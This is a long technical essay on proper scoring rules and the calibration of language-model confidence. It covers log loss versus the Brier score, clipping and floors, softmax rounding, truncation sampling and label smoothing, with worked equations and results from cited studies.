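Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no claim has this form. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed the connection between scoring rules and two-way decisions, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe each proper rule as a mixture of penalties for wrong decisions, in which a weight function sets the proportions. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein concludes that a proper score can express what a probability is worth to someone who will act on it.

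Overstating a probability p as q changes the behaviour only of readers whose thresholds t lie between p and q. Each of them loses t − p on average, so the extra expected loss is ∫ (t − p) w(t) dt from p to q. Under the Brier score, thresholds between 99% and 99.99% carry about 1% of the total weight, and those above 99.99% carry 0.01%. Under log loss, the weight between two thresholds equals the difference in their log odds, so thresholds between 99% and 99.99% carry about as much weight as those between 50% and 99%, and those above 99.99% carry infinite weight. The spherical score puts even less of its weight at the ends than the Brier score does, with a weight of about 2.8 at a threshold of 50%, falling to 1 at 0% and 100%.

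In the threshold form, the choice of scoring rule depends on who the readers are. Hardly anyone needs to know whether a trivia answer is 99.99% or 99.9999% certain, but a pharmacist checking a possibly fatal drug combination might. Even the pharmacist's loss is limited, and Foster and Hart show that a decision problem with bounded gains and losses generates a bounded scoring rule. The penalty in log loss is infinite because it adds up losses across readers with ever more extreme thresholds, each of whom could lose only a limited amount.

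### Should the penalty have a limit?

One argument for log loss is that it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happens. Suppose two forecasters each give that outcome 0.6. One puts the remaining 0.4 on a single alternative, and the other gives 0.2 to each of two alternatives. Their log losses are equal, but their Brier scores, summed over the three outcomes, are 0.32 and 0.24. The second forecaster does better because of how they divided their probability among outcomes that didn't happen. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability of the true outcome should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions.

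When there are three or more outcomes, log loss is the only proper rule that is local, up to rescaling and adding amounts that don't depend on the forecast. To see why, suppose the loss is some smooth function f(x) of the probability x that the forecaster gave to what happened. If honesty is best, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't lower the average loss. For outcomes with true probabilities x and y, this requires

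x f′(x) = y f′(y)

With at least three outcomes, x and y can be any positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so x f′(x) must have the same value for every x. Only a multiple of ln x plus a constant has this property. In *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, McCutcheon credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who assumed that f is smooth. He shows that the result holds without this assumption.

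A good scoring rule may not have to be local. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued against locality and prefer rules that give credit for near misses. If the true temperature is 70 °C, a forecast that puts most of its probability on 71 °C seems better than one that puts it on 100 °C, but neither log loss nor the Brier score rewards it for being closer.

Locality also gives no reason to prefer log loss to the Brier score for grading a stated confidence. An answer is either right or wrong, so the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, and the Brier score is local too. The argument does apply to token probabilities, where there are thousands of possible outcomes, and it matters in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Computing a Brier score for the whole string would require the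 probability of every one of them, but log loss requires only the probability of the string that occurs in the training text. Shao and colleagues get around this by applying the Brier and spherical scores to one token at a time, which requires only the probabilities over the vocabulary.

The infinite penalty is harder to defend. The economist Reinhard Selten, who gave a set of axioms that single out the Brier score, objected in 1998 that log loss is hypersensitive. If one forecaster says "100%" about 1,000 claims, of which 999 are true, and another says "50%" about all of them, the first has an average Brier score of 0.001 and the second has 0.25. Under log loss, the first has an infinite average and the second has 0.69, so the first ranks below the second despite being right about all but one claim, while the second said nothing useful. Very small probabilities cause a similar problem. If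 an event happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of one in a million and another gave it one in a trillion, the second has twice the log loss, although hardly any track record could have shown which of them was better calibrated.

Errors in grading make the problem worse. Suppose an assistant knows every answer and always says "99.99%", but one entry in 500 in the answer key is wrong. More than 99% of its log loss then comes from the faulty entries. Under any strictly proper rule, it would do best on average by reporting 99.8%, the chance that the key marks it right. Log loss penalizes departing from that figure much more than the Brier score does.

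Defenders of log loss can reply that the first forecaster could easily have avoided the infinite loss. If they had said "99.99%" each time, their average log loss would have been 0.009, far better than 0.69. The rule gives them an infinite loss for claiming that an error was impossible, and dropping that claim would have added almost nothing to their loss on the forecasts they got right. The penalty also matches how Bayes' theorem treats a probability of 0. The difference between two forecasters' total log losses is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, and a forecaster who gave probability 0 to something that happened has a likelihood of 0 from then on.

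Betting has the same structure. Suppose a gambler always stakes all their money, divided among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Each result multiplies their wealth by an amount proportional to the probability they gave it, so each extra unit of log loss lowers the logarithm of their wealth by one unit. If they put everything on one outcome and lose, their wealth falls to zero, which corresponds to an infinite log loss.

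The choice between log loss and the Brier score therefore depends largely on how mistakes combine. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so a single 0 makes the probability of the whole text 0, and an infinite loss describes that failure accurately. The harms from an assistant's wrong answers to different users mostly add up instead of multiplying, and each is limited, which makes a bounded rule like the Brier score easier to justify for stated confidence. Log loss could still be the better choice there if many users need to distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

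### What a model learns from a confident mistake

Training uses gradient descent, which changes the model in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss most quickly. A network that estimates whether a claim is true usually computes log odds z and converts them to a probability, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the loss with respect to z determines how strongly each example pushes the log odds up or down.

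Let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The slope of log loss with respect to q is (q − y)/(q(1 − q)), and the slope of the Brier score is 2(q − y). When z changes by a small amount, q changes by q(1 − q) times as much. Multiplying gives the slopes with respect to log odds:

log loss: q − y

Brier score: 2(q − y)q(1 − q)

For a claim that turns out to be false, the pushes are:

| Model's probability | Push from log loss | Push from Brier score |
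|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

The Brier score produces the strongest correction when the model gives a wrong answer a probability of two-thirds, and the correction weakens above that. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is near its maximum, but the correction is 5,000 times weaker than under log loss because the penalty hardly changes with the log odds. Log loss has no upper limit, but its gradient with respect to the log odds never exceeds 1, so confident mistakes produce strong but finite corrections.

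Suppose a model gives 99.99% to claims that are true only 90% of the time. Averaged over true and false claims, the gradient pushing its log odds down is about 0.1 under log loss and about 0.00002 under the Brier score. Both losses are lowest at 90%, but a model trained on the Brier score could take a very long time to reach it.

These slopes apply when the loss is computed from a probability that the network outputs directly. An assistant states its confidence in text, which reinforcement learning changes by comparing the rewards of different responses. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict news events. They sample eight responses to each question and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

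Suppose four of the eight responses give an event a probability of 99%, the other four give it 90%, and it doesn't happen. The two halves' rewards differ by 0.17 under the Brier score and by 2.3 under log loss. With probabilities of 99.9% and 99%, the Brier difference shrinks to 0.02, but the log loss difference is still 2.3. If all eight responses give 99.9%, they get the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves nothing to learn from under either rule. A large penalty for false certainty can therefore change what the model says only if some of its responses are less certain than others.

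### Clipping and floors

An infinite reward or penalty would break this kind of training, so developers who use log loss for stated confidence cap it. Turtel and colleagues clip every forecast to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring it, which limits the loss for a wrong forecast to about 6.9. They note that clipping penalises overconfident forecasts near 0 less than the original rule would.

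Clipping leaves log loss proper but not strictly proper. A report of 100% counts as 99.9%, so an assistant that is 99.95% sure neither gains nor loses by saying "100%". One that is 99.8% sure still does best by saying "99.8%". In terms of thresholds, clipping removes all the weight below 0.001 and above 0.999, and Gneiting and Raftery show that a rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight.

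A floor under the score looks almost the same as clipping but has a different effect. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains language models to search for evidence and forecast events, uses the Brier score for its main results and also tests a log score with a floor. If the model gave the actual outcome a probability below 0.001, the floored score uses 0.001 instead. This limits the penalty for being wrong to 6.9 but doesn't limit the credit for being right, so raising confidence beyond 99.9% adds a little credit without increasing the penalty for being wrong.

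Ye and colleagues prove with a counterexample that the floored score isn't proper. In it, a forecaster's chance of being wrong, δ, is below 0.001. The floor makes the penalty for being wrong the same whether the forecaster reports 1 − δ or 1. If the forecast is right, the loss is −ln(1 − δ) for the honest report and zero for the exaggerated one. Exaggerating therefore lowers the average loss by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), which is always positive.

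The incentive to exaggerate begins even before 99.9%. For a forecaster with a larger chance of error δ, an honest report has an average loss of

−(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) − δ ln δ

Reporting 100% has an average loss of δ × 6.908, because ln 1,000 is about 6.908. For small δ, the first term of the honest loss is close to δ. Dividing everything by δ shows that exaggeration pays when

6.908 < 1 − ln δ, approximately

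This holds if δ is below about 0.0027, which is the floor multiplied by e, the base of natural logarithms. A forecaster who is more than about 99.73% sure therefore gains by claiming certainty. With a floor of 0.01, that threshold would be about 97.3%.

An assistant that is right 99.8% of the time would have these average losses:

| Rule | Says 99.8% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0144 | infinite |
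| Log loss with clipping at 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.0144 | 0.0148 |
| Log loss with a floor of 0.001 | 0.0144 | 0.0138 |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe clipping at both ends, with the same limit of 0.001. But their formula for a wrong answer takes the logarithm of the smaller of 1 − q and 0.999, which still gives the logarithm of 0 if the model states full confidence. Taking the larger of 1 − q and 0.001 would give the clipping they describe. They also argue that clipping has only a minor effect if the limit is small enough.

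The effect of clipping also depends on the reporting scale. In their experiments, the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so its highest report below full confidence is 9, or 90%. Without clipping, "10" would never be its best report if there were any chance of error. With clipping as they describe it, "10" counts as 99.9% and becomes the best report once the model is more than about 97.8% sure, compared with 95% under the Brier score. On a scale of whole percentages, "100%" becomes the best report at 99.6% under clipped log loss and at 99.5% under the Brier score. On that scale, clipping at 0.001 removes almost all of the extra protection that log loss gives against claims of certainty.

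## Does training on next-word prediction make a model certain?

Next-word prediction never makes a model completely certain of the next token, because the function that produces token probabilities can't produce a 0 or a 1, except by rounding. For the same reason, developers don't need clipping to avoid an infinite loss when they apply log loss to these probabilities. Training can bring the model very close to certainty, and how close depends mainly on whether the training text leaves any doubt about what comes next.

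### Softmax and rounding

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The exponential of any number is above 0, so every token gets some probability and no token gets all of it. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If "70", "71" and "100" were the only tokens and had logits of 10, 7.5 and 5, their probabilities would be 0.918, 0.075 and 0.006. With two tokens, the gap is the log odds.

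Computers round, however. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Programs usually subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, so the top token contributes exactly 1 to the sum and a token that trails it by a gap g contributes e^(−g). That contribution is too small to change the sum once g exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. At a gap of 17, the program therefore gives the top token a probability of exactly 1. The other token still has a probability of about 0.00000004, because the format can store very small numbers on their own. That probability rounds to 0 only at a gap of roughly 87 to 104, depending on the hardware. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) calls the first failure absorption and the second underflow.

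If the top token's probability rounds to 1 but the text continues with the other token, the loss is about 17 rather than infinite, because programs compute log loss from the logits and the gap between the two tokens' logits is about 17. If the text continues with the top token, the loss is exactly 0, and that example no longer strengthens the model's preference for that token.

### A little probability for every word

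Log loss is very high when the text contains a token to which the model gave almost no probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that language models often go through their training text only once, so each step tests the model on text it hasn't seen. Unless the model can identify exactly which tokens are impossible, it gets a lower loss by leaving some probability on all of them.

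They describe the result as a mixture:

P(word) = λ × P\*(word) + (1 − λ) × Q(word)

Here P\* is the true distribution of the next word, Q spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. If λ is 0.99 and there are 50,000 words, each impossible word has a probability of about two in ten million. Together they get 1%, and in a text of 500 words the chance of drawing at least one word from Q is over 99%. Hewitt and colleagues built a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four and smoothed it in this way. Its text turned to nonsense after the first stray word, because the phrases that followed were not in its training data.

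N-gram models, which predicted the next word long before neural networks did, count how often each word followed a given phrase in the training text. Most combinations never occur there, so the raw counts give them a probability of 0, and the log loss becomes infinite if even one appears in a new text. The people who built these models therefore moved some probability to the unseen combinations.

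In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession, a formula for estimating the probability of unseen events. If something has succeeded s times in n independent trials, the rule gives the next trial a success probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 successes in 100 trials, this is 101/102, or about 99.02%. Predicting the observed frequency of 100% would make the log loss infinite at the first failure, whereas Laplace's estimate keeps it finite.

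The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every success rate r between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After 100 successes, each rate has a weight proportional to r¹⁰⁰, and the average rate is

∫ r¹⁰¹ dr ÷ ∫ r¹⁰⁰ dr = (1/102) ÷ (1/101) = 101/102

As with the exactly fair coin, this even spread gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 1. Someone who gives "it always succeeds" a probability of 0.5, and spreads the other half evenly, will be 99.99% sure of success on the next attempt after the same 100 successes. Laplace saw that background knowledge matters. He used his rule to get odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident.

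With m possible outcomes, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + m), which works badly for language. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and one of them followed a phrase all 100 times, the rule would give that word a probability of only 101/50,100, or 0.2%. Neural networks need less smoothing because they share evidence between similar contexts. For example, Hewitt and colleagues describe a model that has learned that "home" can appear where "house" did.

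### Confidence that keeps rising

On examples that a model can fit perfectly, log loss keeps pushing the model toward certainty. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number w, the log odds it gives to the right answer, and the right answer is always the same. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which falls whenever w rises but never reaches 0. No finite w is best, so training keeps raising w.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this happens to any linear model that can classify all its training examples correctly. After t steps, the size of its weights is roughly proportional to ln t, and its loss is roughly proportional to 1/t. In the one-number example with a step size of 1, the implied chance of error is about 1/t, or one in a million after a million steps. The model's probability would round to exactly 1 after about 17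 million steps.

The Brier score doesn't remove this tendency, because it is also lowest when the model predicts 100% if the data contain no exceptions. But its gradient fades faster near certainty, so in the same example the implied chance of error is still about one in 2,000 after a million steps.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data:

| | After 50 passes | After 4,000 passes |
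|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0% |
| Training log loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Log loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The classifier got more of the held-out images right, but its log loss on them more than doubled because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues write that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise developers to watch the error rate instead. That is good advice for people who need only the label, but the model did get worse for people who rely on its probabilities.

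In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues saw the same thing in a 110-layer image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities overfitted. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 shrinks a gap of 10 between two logits to 5, which lowers a probability of 99.995% to 99.3% without changing the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a large part of miscalibration is usually general over- or underconfidence, which this method can correct.

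More recent theory explains how a strictly proper loss can produce false certainty. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a linear model whose training labels are partly random. If the model has at least as many adjustable numbers as examples, it can fit every label, including those due to chance. They prove that if training stops at the right time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, but if training never stops, the log loss on new examples goes to infinity and the calibration error doesn't go away. The right time in their proof depends on the true probabilities, so a developer would have to estimate it, for instance by watching the loss on held-out data.

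Rounding can stop this growth, but it can stop useful learning too. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Once the networks got all the training sums right, further training mostly scaled up the logits, which lowered the loss without changing any answers. The right answer's probability then rounded to 1 for more and more sums, and learning stalled, sometimes before the networks had made any progress on new sums. The stall came later with 64-bit numbers, because the probability doesn't round to 1 until the logit gap reaches about 37.

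### What pretraining does

Pretraining text differs from these examples because the same words can continue in different ways. After "My name", some pages have "is" and others have "was". Log loss on such text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so training does not keep pushing confidence up. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that pretraining therefore promotes calibration, as long as the training text is representative of the model's later task.

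Nakkiran and colleagues found that this calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. They drew 50 answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly. To see why, suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each question of some kind, but only 60% of those answers are right. The model could lower its log loss by moving some probability away from these answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn.

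For this to work, the model needs some information, before it writes the first word, about how often it will give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict those frequencies from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted best were also the best calibrated. When pretrained models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, their calibration broke down and they became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even though it made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers.

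Next-word prediction by itself doesn't seem to make models too sure of short answers, but later training can. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning.

### Cutting off the tail

The program that runs a model can still turn small probabilities into exact zeros. A common method, top-p sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to 0 and rescales those of the kept tokens to add up to 1.

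Hewitt and colleagues argue that truncation undoes the smoothing. Log loss leaves probability on words that don't belong, and truncation tries to recover the words that have some probability under the true distribution, P\*. The two steps are compatible because a model must give rare words some probability to score well on other people's text, but can leave them out of its own text without penalty.

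But top-p sampling often removes too many words. After "Donald", the language model GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. At a level of 0.95, top-p sampling keeps only that word, so 0.96 becomes 1 and the program can never write "Donald Duck". Hewitt and colleagues propose eta-sampling, which removes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed limit, such as 0.0009, and a second limit that falls as the probability is spread over more words. After "Donald", the fixed limit is the lower of the two, but if 1,000 words were equally likely, the second would be lower, at 0.00003. Human readers found long documents written with eta-sampling more plausible than those written with top-p sampling.

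Truncation can also affect the confidence that an assistant states. In the earlier example, a user asks a model how sure it is, and the model gives "100" a probability of 0.6, "95" 0.25 and "90" 0.15. Top-p sampling with a level of 0.8 removes "90" and raises the chance of "100%" from 60% to about 71%. With a level of 0.5, the assistant says "100%" every time. A user who sees only the answer can't tell that this certainty came from a sampling setting.

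P\* is also a distribution over what people write, and what people write may be false. In the boiling-water example, a model might give "100" a probability of 0.96 even when the question is about Everest, and truncation at 0.95 would then remove the right answer.

### Training on other losses

Shao and colleagues tested whether the Brier and spherical scores could replace log loss. Among the translation and summarization models they trained from scratch, those using log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, followed by those using the spherical score and then the Brier score. The researchers suggest that log loss may benefit from larger gradients early in training. The comparison also favoured log loss because they used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for it.

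The other losses did better in fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues took models trained on log loss and switched the loss for the last part of training. They also used the three losses to tune two larger models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, to follow instructions. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how closely the output matches a human translation or summary, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Log loss throughout | Brier fine-tuning | Spherical fine-tuning |
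|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, small model (BLEU) | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| English to French, small model (BLEU) | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| News summaries, small model (ROUGE-1) | 39.72 | 40.20 | 40.20 |
| English to German, LLaMA-7B (BLEU) | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| English to German, LLaMA-13B (BLEU) | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |

The gains are small except for LLaMA-7B. Shao and colleagues didn't report calibration error, but they tracked the log, Brier and spherical scores on English-to-German test sentences. Fine-tuning on the Brier or spherical score improved both of those scores and made the log score much worse. Giving unlikely words even less probability would have this effect, since bounded scores hardly penalize a model for giving a word one chance in a billion instead of one in a million. A general rise in confidence could also worsen the log score, and the experiment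 doesn't separate the two explanations.

Other researchers have replaced softmax. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, subtracts the same amount from every logit and sets negative results to 0, choosing the amount so that the rest add up to 1. For logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, it subtracts 1.25 and gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. A top token that leads all the others by 1 or more gets a probability of exactly 1. Entmax is a family of functions with a setting α that includes softmax (α = 1) and sparsemax (α = 2). The lead needed for a probability of 1 is 1/(α − 1), which is 2 at α = 1.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

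Log loss doesn't work with exact zeros, so sparsemax and entmax, which can produce them, have their own loss. Shao and colleagues prove that as long as the correct word has a probability above 0, this loss is equivalent to a power score, a family of proper rules that includes the Brier score. If the correct word has a probability of 0, a loss computed only from the probabilities can't raise its logit, because a small change in the logit leaves the probability at 0. The entmax loss avoids this by using the logits directly. On data without exceptions, it also reaches its minimum at finite logits, so the weights can stop growing, but the model then gives a probability of exactly 1. Shao and colleagues report no experiments with sparsemax or entmax, so their work doesn't show how either affects calibration.

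Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tried losses for fine-tuning that depend only on the probability p of the correct token:

loss = (1 − p^α)/α

As α approaches 0, this becomes log loss. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which barely corrects tokens that the model considers very unlikely. Li and colleagues found that the better choice depends on what the model already knows:

| Training task and model | Average probability of training tokens beforehand | Score with log loss | Score with 1 − p |
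|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2% | 0% |

For mathematics, the log loss worked about as well as 1 − p when it left out tokens with a probability below 0.2. Li and colleagues conclude that when a model is already strong in a subject, the training tokens it gives the lowest probabilities are mostly noise.

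These gains in accuracy may come with worse calibration. With two possible tokens, 1 − p is the same as the absolute-difference penalty described earlier, so its average is lowest when the model gives the more likely token a probability of 1. The exaggeration is milder at α = 0.5. If the next token is "70" 60% of the time and "71" otherwise, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "70" a probability of about 0.69. Li and colleagues didn't measure calibration after training. They measured confidence only as the average probability of the training tokens. In mathematics, 1 − p raised this average more than log loss did, which could reflect better knowledge or exaggeration.

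### Why a token probability near 1 isn't certainty about a claim

GPT-2 also gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", where there is no claim to be sure of. The figure only reflects how people usually continue the phrase. If an assistant has wrongly written that water on Everest boils at "100 °", it may still give "C" a probability of 0.999, because "C" is easy to predict whether or not the temperature is right.

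An assistant can also be sure of a claim without giving any token a high probability. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) notes that next-word training counts "mother" as an error if the text has "mom", although the two words mean the same thing. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.48 is 96% sure of the meaning but less than half sure of the word. The effect grows with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of only 0.82, even if every alternative wording would make the same claim.

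Softmax gives every word in the vocabulary some probability, even unrelated words, so a small probability on a wrong answer, such as "5" after "2 + 2 =", isn't in itself doubt about a claim.

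## What does label smoothing do to a model's confidence?

On examples without exceptions, log loss keeps pushing a model towards certainty because the target for the right label is a probability of exactly 1. Label smoothing moves that target slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all the labels, which in a language model are the tokens in the vocabulary. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for an image classifier.

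### The smoothed target

Let K be the number of labels and e the smoothing rate, which is often 0.1. Smoothing takes a share e of the probability away from the right label and divides it equally among all K labels, including the right one. The targets are then

right label: 1 − e + e/K

each other label: e/K

Log loss is strictly proper, so its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets. In a softmax, the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The best gap between the right label and any other is therefore

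ln[(1 − e + e/K) ÷ (e/K)] = ln(K(1 − e)/e + 1)

This is finite whenever e is above 0. Without smoothing, no finite gap is best. At a rate of 0.1, the targets are:

| Number of labels | Right label | Each other label | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 9.1 |
| 128,000 | 0.9000008 | 0.0000008 | 14.0 |

The number of labels in the last row is about the vocabulary size of Meta's Llama 3 models. The gap grows with the number of labels because each wrong label gets a smaller share of the same 10%. With 128,000 tokens, the right token is still more than a million times as probable as any other.

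With label smoothing, the loss increases when the model's confidence goes above the target. With two labels and a target of 95%, the loss is 0.199 if the model gives the right label a probability of 95%, and 0.495 if it gives it 99.995%. If q is the probability of the right label, the slope of the loss with respect to the log odds is q − 0.95, instead of q − 1 without smoothing, so training raises q when it is below 95% and lowers it when it is above.

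### A limit that doesn't depend on the evidence

Cromwell's rule and label smoothing both exclude probabilities of 0 and 1. But Cromwell's rule lets a probability get as close to 1 as the evidence justifies, while smoothing sets the same limit for every example. A true-or-false classifier with a smoothing rate of 0.1 has the same 95% target for "2 + 2 = 4" and a claim it can barely judge.

We can see the difference by comparing smoothing with Laplace's rule of succession. Huang and colleagues prove that smoothing amounts to combining each label with a prior belief that is the same for every input. With two labels and a rate of 0.1, this prior counts as 1/18 of an imaginary observation of each label, added to every real observation. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in total. After 100 successes in 100 trials, the two methods give

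Laplace: (100 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) = 99.0%

smoothing: (100 + 100/18) ÷ (100 + 200/18) = 95%

After a million successes, Laplace's rule gives 99.9999% but label smoothing still gives 95%, because smoothing's imaginary observations increase in proportion to the real ones. If the model is right every time, smoothing trains it to understate its chance of being right by five percentage points.

As an alternative, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests getting softer targets by asking several people to label each example and using the distribution of their answers. If nine of ten people call an animal a wolf and one calls it a dog, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. These targets vary with the difficulty of the example, but if all ten people agree, the target is 1 again.

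### Undoing the smoothing

If the true probability of a label is p, the smoothed target s is

s = (1 − e)p + e/K

Anyone who knows the smoothing rate can solve this for p:

p = (s − e/K) ÷ (1 − e)

With two labels and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the correction raises a reported 77% to 80%, and 95% to 100%. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, give the same correction in matrix form.

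The correction is unreliable near certainty. Smoothing turns true probabilities of 99% and 99.99% into 94.1% and 94.99%, so an error of one percentage point in the model's output is enough to mistake one for the other. If the model outputs 97%, the formula gives 102%, which isn't a valid probability. The formula also assumes that training has brought the model's outputs to their smoothed targets, which brief fine-tuning may not do.

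### Smoothing as an assumption about wrong labels

Szegedy and colleagues note that replacing each label, with probability e, by a label drawn at random gives the same targets. The random label is sometimes the right one, so if e is 0.1, 5% of labels are wrong when there are two possible labels and 9.99% when there are 1,000. A smoothed model in effect predicts the label that a person with this error rate would give.

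If the training labels contain errors, then in theory, correcting for them means doing the opposite of smoothing. Suppose one entry in 500 in an answer key is wrong. A true-or-false model trained on this key without smoothing learns to give true claims a probability of 99.8%. Correcting for the known error rate would raise this to 100%, but smoothing at 0.1 lowers it to about 94.8%. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows that when errors are equally common for both labels, two standard corrections are equivalent to smoothing at a negative rate.

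Lukasik and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. Smoothing raised a 32-layer network's accuracy on correctly labelled test photos from 57.1% to 60.7%. They suggest that smoothing shrinks the network's weights, which makes it harder for the network to fit the wrong labels. Calibration improved slightly at a smoothing rate of 0.1 but worsened at 0.2. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111 without smoothing, 0.108 at 0.1 and 0.156 at 0.2.

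### Bounded losses barely enforce the limit

The target sets the limit on a model's confidence, but the loss determines the penalty for exceeding it. The earlier example from Shao and colleagues, in which the correct probability is 0.901 for one of 100 options and 0.001 for each of the others, is label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. A model that gives the right label a probability of 1 receives an infinite penalty under log loss but almost none under the Brier and spherical scores.

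Label smoothing also puts only weak pressure on confidence during training. Suppose a model with two labels gives the right one a probability of 99.99%, and smoothing at 0.1 sets the target at 95%. The gradient pushing the model's log odds back towards that target is about 0.05 under log loss and 0.00001 under the Brier score. Under the loss 1 − p, which some researchers have tried for fine-tuning, the best report is still 1 with the same smoothing.

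Shao and colleagues repair this by adding a log loss term for any label whose probability is below e/K. The term is 0 when the model meets the smoothed target, so it doesn't change the best report, but it makes the penalty for ignoring the smoothing infinite. They tested it on translations of TED talks from ten languages into English. With ordinary log loss, smoothing had raised the average BLEU score from 32.81 to 33.91. They then fine-tuned the smoothed models on the bounded losses:

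| Fine-tuning loss | No smoothing | Smoothing | Smoothing with the extra log term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 33.63 | 33.80 | 34.49 |
| Spherical | 33.86 | 33.89 | 34.43 |

Smoothing the bounded losses had little effect until the extra term made the model pay for ignoring it.

### Image classifiers and translation

Szegedy and colleagues wanted better accuracy and didn't measure calibration. They argued that a model with very large logit gaps adapts slowly, because the gradient for each logit can't exceed 1. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, a smoothing rate of 0.1 cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, used smoothing for speech recognition. They gave the remaining probability to nearby characters in the transcript rather than spreading it over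 every character, since skipping a character was a likely mistake.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured calibration and compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number after training. The ECEs were:

| Task | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
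| ImageNet photos | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English-to-German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

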